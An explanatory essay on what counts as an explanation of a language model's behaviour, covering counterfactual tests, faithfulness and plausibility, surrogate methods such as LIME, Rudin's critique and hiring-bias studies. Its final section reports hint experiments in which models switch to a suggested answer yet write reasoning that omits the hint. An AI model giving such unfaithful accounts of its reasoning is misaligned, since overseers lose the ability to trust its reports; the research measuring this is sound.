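# Explaining a language model's behaviour to people: what counts as an explanation

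## What there is to explain in a language model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. In this way it can write a letter, answer a question or recommend whom to hire. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An explanation of a model's behaviour is an account, given to someone, of why or how the model produced an output or behaves as it does. A rejected job applicant may ask "why did it say that?" to contest the decision, while an engineer may ask the same question to fix a fault.

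### How a model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, short units that may be whole words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside a model, gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in one version of Llama. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every list. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. Part of each layer's adjustment is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text but never from later ones.

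After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the text so far is the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the result is P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each next token given all the tokens before it. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model that Lincroft and colleagues use predicts "Rome".

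The software then picks one token, a step called sampling. It takes either the most probable token or one chosen by a random draw that favours more probable tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. Each run depends only on the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the lists. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different replies. Sometimes the full explanation for why the model produced one word rather than another is that the two had similar probabilities and the draw happened to pick the first.

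Training sets the model's weights in two broad stages. Pre-training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of existing text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant by adjusting the weights further, using curated examples and rewards for outputs that score well.

Recent models also write a chain of thought before they answer, in which they restate the problem, try approaches and check interim results. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, this text can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It affects the answer because every token in it becomes input to all the later runs of the model. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes it as an external memory for intermediate results. But the survey also reports an experiment in which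 models still solved complex problems when researchers replaced the words with dots, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from what the words mean.

Developers strengthen the habit in post-training by rewarding chains of thought that lead to correct answers, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes. The reward depends on the answer, not on whether the text describes how the model reached it. Most users never see the original text. OpenAI returns only summaries of it, and Anthropic does the same for Claude, using a different model to write the summary, according to its documentation page *Thinking*.

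### Why nobody can read the reasons off the weights

Someone who holds a model's weights can recompute every step of this procedure and print every activation, but they get only numbers. In an ordinary program that screens job applications, an engineer can find out why one was rejected by searching for the line of code that sets a minimum of five years' experience. A language model contains no such line, because nobody wrote its rules. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an automatic process tunes billions of parameters on large datasets, and that people who know the training objective, the data and the architecture still fail to predict many of the resulting capabilities.

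Many neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to follow a hiring decision through the layers by looking for one neuron that stands for "experience" and another that stands for "disability". One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more concepts than its activations have numbers. An activation of d numbers has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to one another, so that each could carry a concept without disturbing the rest. If slight overlaps do little harm, the model can use many more directions. Each concept would then be spread over many neurons, so a single neuron would respond to many concepts.

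*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, warns that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed responses could arise in other ways. But the mixed responses have been observed, and they are enough to prevent us from interpreting a model one neuron at a time.

### What "why did it say that?" can ask

Even if we could see everything inside a model, a person asking why it gave an output would have to say which kind of "why" they meant. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three things researchers trace an output to: features of the input, components of the model, and items in the training data. Three research communities formed around these and have worked largely apart, although Zhang and colleagues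 argue that they use much the same techniques. Biologists similarly distinguish the mechanism that causes an animal's behaviour from the way the behaviour develops over its lifetime, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies that distinction to machines, with training in place of development. But people who ask "why?" often want to know what makes the answer right instead.

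Suppose a company uses a language model to screen applications for a job in IT support. The advertisement asks for five years' experience. One applicant has two, and mentions a disability. The model rejects the application. Here is a possible answer to each version of the question:

- What in the input mattered? The sentence about the disability. If the applicant had left it out, the model would have accepted the same application.
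- What computation ran? In the deeper layers, the part of the activations that represents the disability pushed down the score for "accept" relative to the score for "reject".
- What in training produced the habit? Post-training used few examples that present disabled people as the equals of others, and it left the model with weights that count a disability against a candidate.
- What makes the answer correct? The advertisement requires five years' experience and the applicant has two.

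All four answers could be true of the same rejection. The first three give causes. The fourth, about experience, is a justification. It gives a good reason for the decision, and that reason would be just as good if the figure of two years had made no difference to the output. Anyone can check it without running the model, by comparing the advertisement with the application, but checking the causes takes experiments. The justification doesn't settle the applicant's complaint, because the same model would not have rejected an equally inexperienced person who mentioned no disability.

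Philosophers draw the same distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But if the minister is corrupt, her motive may be the profit to her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In that case, only the profit explains her decision, even though the tax will also reduce obesity.

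*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, notes that a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how the system made it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) accuses researchers of confusing justifications with explanations. It objects to pictures that seem to show an image classifier relying on the same parts of an object that a person would look at. Such pictures persuade people to trust the model, but a technique tuned to produce them may no longer match what the model does. The paper concedes that people also often justify their own actions and may not know their actual reasons.

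### How to test a claim about causes

According to the answer about the disability, the model would have accepted the applicant if they had left the sentence out. Claims of this form rest on a counterfactual, a version of the input or of the model's internal state that differs from the actual one in a stated respect. Testing such a claim requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

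It is fairly easy to measure how inputs affect a model's behaviour. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations. The profiles explicitly stated qualifications and demographic attributes, and the study estimated how much weight each attribute carried. Post-trained models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without disabilities. They selected women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates.

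Such results for one model may not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran more than 24,000 paired comparisons on each of 14 models. It found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap.

These figures are averages, so they cannot show what decided one person's case. The test for the applicant in the example is to run her application again without the sentence about the disability. A single rerun proves little because sampling involves chance. It is better to compare the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" with and without the sentence, or to run both versions many times.

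Intervening on a model's internal states requires access to its activations. The standard illustration in Lincroft and colleagues' paper uses two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the first and stores its activations, then runs the second, which the model answers with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer on the Colosseum prompt. If it still answers "Rome", the information that mattered was somewhere else.

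*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) applied the same logic to hiring. The study found a direction in the models' activations that tracks how expert a person seems. It then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names altered to signal race and gender. Pushing the activations forwards or backwards along that direction changed how many candidates the models hired, so a representation of expertise plays a part in those decisions. This is far from a full account of the computation, which would also have to cover everything else that affected the decisions.

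Training is harder to experiment on, because the clean test is to retrain the model on different data. Wang and colleagues instead compared ten pairs of models with the same architecture, where only one model in each pair had been post-trained. Post-training made the penalty for disability 152% larger. It raised the weight on every qualification by even more, 235% to 352%, so the models had become more sensitive to nearly everything in an application.

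The training data are public for one family of models, Olmo 3. In the safety portion of its post-training data, examples that advocate equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the pattern in the decisions, but it is weaker evidence than the paired models provide, because data and behaviour can match for other reasons.

Training can cause behaviour that nothing in the conversation explains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit, which began with GPT-5.1, of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. One optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The company found that a reward meant to encourage this personality had scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit had also spread to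 conversations in which nobody had selected the personality, so users there could not have found the cause in their prompts.

### Four things that people offer as explanations

Someone who wants to know why the model rejected the application may receive any of four things.

A self-explanation is a model's statement, in ordinary language, of why it gave an answer. The model generates it token by token after the answer, as a continuation of the conversation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) stresses that this makes the explanation an output like any other.

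The chain of thought comes from the same procedure but precedes the answer, which can therefore depend on it.

Researchers produce a trace of internal computation by recording what happens inside the model during a run and working out which internal steps led to the output. Circuit tracing is one method for doing this.

Text generated from activations comes from a second model trained to describe activations in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a third model to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and score the description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

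These accounts can disagree about a single rejection. The self-explanation might cite the three missing years while a trace points to the disability. The more convincing account is not necessarily the more accurate one; researchers call these qualities plausibility and faithfulness. The applicant can usually get only a self-explanation and perhaps a summary of the chain of thought, which makes it hard for her to compare the accounts, because the trace and the text from activations require access to the model's internals.

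## Definitions of explainability, and why a complete description is not an explanation

Whether any of these four accounts explains the rejected application depends on what an explanation has to achieve. Researchers were debating this before language models came into wide use, mostly about simpler systems that sort applicants, patients or images into a few categories. They still use the definitions from that debate.

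### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He traced the demand for interpretability to a gap between what developers can measure and what people care about. An employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but developers can't usually train a model directly for ethics or legality. A good test score therefore doesn't show that the model is acceptable, so people ask how it decides.

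Lipton found that researchers offered people either transparency or post hoc explanations. Transparency means that people understand how the model works. A post hoc explanation is information extracted from a trained model, and it may not reveal how the model works.

Zachary Lipton split transparency into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with blood pressure above a certain value. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution.

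*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested levels, so a simulatable model also has the other two properties. Lipton thought a model could have one without another. To match the accuracy of a neural network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, which may mean nothing to a reader. Such a model is still algorithmically transparent, but it is not decomposable.

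A large language model has none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can work through billions of weights by hand, many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and no proof guarantees in advance what training will produce. Choosing a simple type of model doesn't guarantee transparency either. Lipton pointed out that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. Even a single weight can be misleading, because its value depends on the model's other inputs. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

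Post hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a model responds to, and similar past cases. They let developers keep the most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Lipton noted that people are interpretable only in this sense, since nobody learns a recruiter's reasons by examining her neurons.

Lipton also warned that a plausible explanation can mislead. In one project, researchers trained a program to choose actions in a game and a separate model to explain its strategy in words. They trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its text could sound right without describing the program's decisions. Lipton compared this to hiring and university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real cause was often racial or gender discrimination.

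### Understandable to whom, and for what

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. Because this definition depends on the audience, a model can be interpretable to its developer but not to the applicant it rejects.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked when people need an explanation. Postal services sort letters by machine without one because mistakes do little harm, and aircraft use collision-avoidance systems without one because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the need comes from what they call incompleteness, meaning that people can't fully state what they want from the system. For example, an employer may forbid a model to discriminate by sex but not think of disability.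 Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty because engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's estimated position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a requirement they forgot to write down.

Their paper is best known for three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. Recruiters might review a model's rejections with and without explanations, to see whether the explanations help them catch more wrongful ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare the results with how well people do when other people write the explanations.
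- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, usually with people who aren't experts. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or name a change to the input that would alter the output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure a substitute for understandability, such as the number of rules in a model. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people do understand models with fewer rules better.

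An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which measured simulatability, found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate the model's outputs. An explanation's usefulness also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI system helped people make decisions. Explanations improved people's judgements of whether hotel reviews were deceptive, but added little to what people could already work out for themselves when classifying the sentiment of a text.

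Later work has not produced an agreed definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three kinds of transparency and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Some authors reserve "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and "explainable" for models that come with a separate explanation. *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, a 2026 systematic review, tested whether published definitions support this distinction. It broke each definition into separate pieces of meaning and grouped the recurring ones around the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. The definitions differed in how formal, measurable and specific they were, and in how much they depended on the user, the field and the situation. But the two terms did not separate cleanly, and the review describes them as overlapping regions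 of one larger space.

This finding is about how researchers use words. A model that people can follow is still different from a model with an explanation attached, and much of the dispute described below depends on that difference.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

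Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with the explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. An unfaithful explanation can therefore pass even an application-grounded test, which measures whether the explanation is useful.

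Researchers have tried to test faithfulness in other ways, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It supports a common test for surrogate models, which are simpler models built to imitate a complex one and studied in its place. Researchers measure how often the surrogate's outputs match the original's, which they call fidelity, and treat high fidelity as evidence that the surrogate reveals the original's reasoning.

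The prediction assumption states that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, if two nearly identical applications get the same decision but very different explanations, the explanation method is flawed.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour each word by its importance, rely on this assumption. Suppose the hiring model rejected the applicant, but would have accepted her without the sentence about her disability, or with that sentence and five years' experience. The sentence's effect on the decision then depends on her years of experience. A heat map that gives the sentence and the experience each a fixed importance doesn't show this.

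Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse these assumptions. They observe that researchers mostly use them to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. They think this search will always succeed, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information that it needs to be right on every input. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another. They leave the problem of measuring those degrees to others.

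Completeness is a separate quality, the extent to which an explanation names all the factors that mattered. In the example just given, someone who cites only the disability has named a real cause but left out another. Researchers can check for gaps by erasure, which means deleting the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as unimportant and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the explanation has missed something.

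The most faithful and complete explanation is not necessarily the best one. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake reviews, warns of both faithful accounts that no one can use and friendly stories that are only weakly connected to what the model did.

### Why an exact printout explains nothing

Suppose the company gives the rejected applicant a printout of every weight in the model and every activation from the run that led to her rejection. This account would be as faithful and complete as possible, but she could not read it all. If the model has a hundred billion weights, reading one per second without a break would take her more than three thousand years.

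Even developers with computers can't read the reasons off the numbers, so speed is not the main obstacle. They lack understanding, and several philosophers think that definitions of explainability should start with it. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that attempts to explain have no clear goal until we know what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, proposes that a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regular connections between changes in one thing and changes in another. To grasp it, she must accept that information and be able to use it. The applicant would understand her rejection if she could tell which changes to her application would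 have led to a different decision. The printout contains all the causes, but it doesn't give her that ability.

The printout also doesn't answer any particular question. If she asks why the model rejected her but accepted another candidate with two years' experience, the answer is her disability. If she asks why it rejected her but accepted a disabled candidate with six years' experience, the answer is her shorter experience. The printout of her run is the same in both cases. An explanation has to pick out the causes relevant to the question, as people do in everyday life when they cite one or two causes out of many.

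A complete description can serve as an explanation when the model is simple enough. If a model consists of three short rules, a person can hold all of them in mind and find the part that answers her question. Explainers need to leave things out only because there is a limit to how much a reader can take in, and how much they must leave out depends on how far the model exceeds that limit.

### When leaving something out becomes falsehood

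Scientists face the same problem with complicated parts of nature, and they often assume things they know are false as well as leaving things out. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R as a constant. It assumes that gas molecules don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result. Physicists can add terms for the interactions, and each new term changes the answer by less. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use a different one.

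Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealization. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares the gas law with an idealization that went wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, but on the account Sullivan adopts, a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The Dutch model distorted something that affected the answer to the question people wanted to settle.

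Fleisher applies the idea to LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME creates many variants of the application, changing details such as income and debt, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most importance to variants that resemble the original application. This linear model is a surrogate, valid only for similar cases. LIME presents its largest weights as the explanation, for instance that high debt counted most.

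Critics object that a surrogate like this offers a rationalization, because it calculates differently from the original and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they rule out real understanding, since they apply equally to the gas law. He cites a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. LIME revealed that it relied on snow in the background. The developers learned something true about the classifier that let them predict where it would fail, even though it did not compute a simple weighted sum.

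Fleisher allows more distortion than Sullivan's standard does. He discusses a biological model of why vampire bats share food. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but biologists set them aside to see one causal pattern clearly, the long-term benefit of returning favours.

The company might abuse this permission by telling the applicant that it chose to focus on her experience and had set the disability aside. But Fleisher also holds that if an institution gives someone a reason for how it treated them, that reason must be what actually led to the decision. The applicant wants to know why the company rejected her, and an account distorts the answer if it leaves out the disability, but not if it leaves out the font of her application, provided that the font made no difference.

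Sullivan shows how to turn this into a test. Let b be the original model and e the surrogate. One possible rule, which she calls map, demands that

b(x) = e(x) for every input x,

so the surrogate must always give the same output. A stricter match to the purpose comes from her elimination rule. Let X be all the features of an input, and let I be the features that the surrogate marks as irrelevant. The rule then demands that

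b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set of features Y within I.

The original model must reach the same decision after we remove any feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Suppose an explanation for rejecting an applicant cites only her experience. We can test it by deleting the sentence about her disability. If the model then accepts her, the explanation was false because it left out her disability.

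Existing methods do poorly by these standards. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best surrogate method agreed with the original model in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. In another, researchers built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP, a related method that uses a formula from game theory to divide credit among features, gave explanations that hid the most important feature. Sullivan knows of no experiment that directly tests elimination, so she relies on indirect evidence when she concludes that these methods risk failing it. Fleisher accepts that the methods often disagree with one another and that successful uses may be rare now. He and Sullivan agree that a false surrogate can explain, but they have doubts about the surrogates people currently use.

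The purpose of an explanation also affects what it may leave out. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. This is useful advice even if her gender counted for more, because she can reduce her debt, but it would be misleading as an answer to why the bank refused her. Sullivan asks institutions to make clear whether they are giving advice or explaining the decision. She adds that most people who receive an explanation from a machine don't know where it stops being accurate, whereas physicists know this about the gas law.

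### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the most influential attack on surrogate models. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for people to understand. She wants institutions to make important decisions with models that people can understand directly.

Rudin argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and she concludes that people can't trust the explanation or the model behind it.

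Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate for it. The surrogate depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too.

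Rudin argues that this did not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Suppose that its score falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and slowly after that. A linear surrogate fits a straight line to this curve, so it makes systematic errors at certain ages. If one racial group is younger on average, adding race to the surrogate corrects some of those errors, so race gets a weight even though the original formula contains only age. Rudin concludes that the surrogate could not show that COMPAS uses race, but she does not claim to have shown that COMPAS ignores it.

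COMPAS is a more serious problem for surrogates than the 90% argument. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular defendant. But if two models can agree on every case and use different features, then the model assumption is false, and high fidelity does not establish faithfulness. Someone with access to COMPAS could settle whether it uses race by changing a defendant's race, holding age and record fixed, and seeing whether the score changed. Even if the score stayed the same, scores might still be higher on average for one racial group because of differences in age and record. People could object to that result without making any claim about what the formula contains.

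As an alternative, Rudin presents a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules. The algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

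(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ sets the price of each rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions to COMPAS.

For this model, a complete description does explain the decision. A 19-year-old man can see that the first rule applied to him and would not have applied if he were a woman, and he can object to that. Clerical mistakes are also less likely because there are only a few facts to enter. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. The rules don't explain why young men are arrested more often, but Rudin separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

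She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. COMPAS is an awkward example of the need to replace complicated models. She notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity.

### The replies to Rudin

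Jacovi and Goldberg respond to Rudin that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim someone has to verify. For example, researchers once treated a model's attention to earlier words as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, but later experiments cast doubt on that. The objection has little force against a three-rule list, which anyone can apply by hand, but it has more against complex models whose designers have made one component readable.

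Defenders of post hoc methods also dispute how often Rudin's alternative, a simpler model, is available. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her evidence is strongest for structured data, such as tables of ages and prior offences. Fleisher agrees that people should prefer the simpler model where it performs as well, but adds that many developers see a clear advantage in neural networks for recognising images or translating text.

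Another response is to ask what harm opacity does. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters in medicine insofar as it may prevent doctors from making good decisions with the model or from ensuring that it works on new patients. He weighs post hoc explanation against interpretable design and against reliabilism, the view that a good enough track record justifies trust. Rudin describes a flaw that a track record can fail to reveal. A neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. It could have been highly accurate in tests at hospitals with the same machines, but might have performed far worse elsewhere.

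In *Against Interpretability* (2020), a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes both that there is a black box problem and that it matters as much as people assume. She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they help little with the problems that made people call for interpretability.

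The hiring research partly supports Krishnan. Wang and colleagues needed no definition of interpretability to measure how much models penalise disabled candidates. But the rejected applicant still wants to know what decided her case, and that question is precise enough to test. Krishnan's objection therefore applies more to the vague word than to the specific questions people use it for. Lipton started from the same confusion but concluded only that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which definition they mean. Fleisher thinks one definition could serve for all: a model is interpretable to someone if they can understand it well enough.

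### What changes for language models

Rudin's remedy can still work for part of what companies do with language models. If a company only needs to accept or reject applications based on a few recorded facts, it could try a short list of rules. But it needs a language model to write a letter to the applicant or answer her follow-up questions, and anyone who wants to explain that model's behaviour has to explain a black box.

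The older methods assume that someone has already divided the input into features. LIME, for example, can vary the income and the debt on a loan application, but a prompt has no such list of features. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that score each token and uses an example from fact-checking to show what they miss. The name "Rodney" appears both in the claim and in the evidence for it. The match between them supports the model's verdict, but separate scores for the two tokens can't show that. Other methods therefore score pairs of tokens or longer passages, so researchers must decide what counts as a feature before they can measure its importance.

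Text also has far more combinations to test. Twenty features that are each present or absent give about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Keeping or deleting each token in a 300-token prompt gives about 10⁹⁰. Most of these are gibberish, so if the output changes, the cause may be the broken sentence rather than the missing information. Researchers also can't make arbitrarily small changes to a word. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg consider tests based on the prediction assumption hard to apply to language.

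Long outputs cause a further difficulty. When a language model answers only "accept" or "reject", it behaves like the classifiers in the older research, and we can compare the probabilities of the two answers. If it writes a 300-token rejection letter, each token has its own causes, which include the tokens before it. Sullivan's map rule requires a surrogate to give the same output as the original. With random sampling, the original model may not write the same letter twice, so even an exact copy could fail the rule. Researchers would have to compare probabilities instead, or decide when two differently worded letters mean the same thing.

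Herrera (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that language models require us to reconsider what an explanation is, because they generate text by probability and have no fixed features or rules to point to. He adds truthfulness and contrastivity to faithfulness and plausibility. Truthfulness is agreement with the facts or with the source text, and contrastivity is how well an explanation shows why the model chose one option over another. Suppose the hiring model explains a rejection by writing that the advertisement asks for five years' experience and the applicant has two. This explanation is truthful and plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model would have accepted her without the sentence about her disability. Contrastivity is simple to apply when there are two possible decisions, but when the model writes a letter, the person asking for an explanation must first say what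 it could have written instead.

Herrera also requires a faithful explanation to avoid simplification. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out everything except the printout. Sun offers a more workable description, in which explanations of language models are inherently simplified approximations. The aim is to keep them as close to the underlying computation as possible while people can still understand and use them.

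A chain of thought doesn't fit Lipton's division between transparency and post hoc explanation. It is ordinary text, so reading it doesn't show how the model computes. But the answer can depend on it, so researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This test makes no sense for a self-explanation that the model writes after answering.

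## Written reasoning that leaves out a hint in the prompt

A chain of thought can help cause an answer and still leave out other causes. To find these omissions, researchers add a hint to the prompt and, when the hint affects the answer, check whether the model mentions it.

### How the hint test works

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question with B. A researcher asks the question again, but adds a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The model now answers D. Only the hint differs between the two prompts, so the hint changed the answer. The researcher then reads the chain of thought from the second run. If the model wrote that it was deferring to the professor, it acknowledged the hint. If it instead wrote several paragraphs of chemistry that arrive at D and never mentioned the professor, its written reasoning left out the hint that changed its answer.

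Only switches to the suggested answer count. The score is

(switches in which the model acknowledges the hint) / (all switches).

If 100 hints cause 30 switches, and the model acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, its score is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. When that letter marked a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

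Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six types of hint. Among the cases where the model switched its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

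### The test on newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. The software always picked the most probable token, so it is unlikely that many changes of answer were due to chance. Five of the hint types added text to the prompt and caused 10,276 switches to the suggested answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the hint.

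By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the switches. The lowest rate was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have clearly higher rates than smaller ones. The rate depended heavily on the type of hint and the scoring method. Young also scored the chains by searching for key phrases and sending only the chains without a match to a panel of three other models.

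| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
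| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint added no text but moved the suggested answer to the first position. It caused only 186 further switches, so Young left it out of this comparison.

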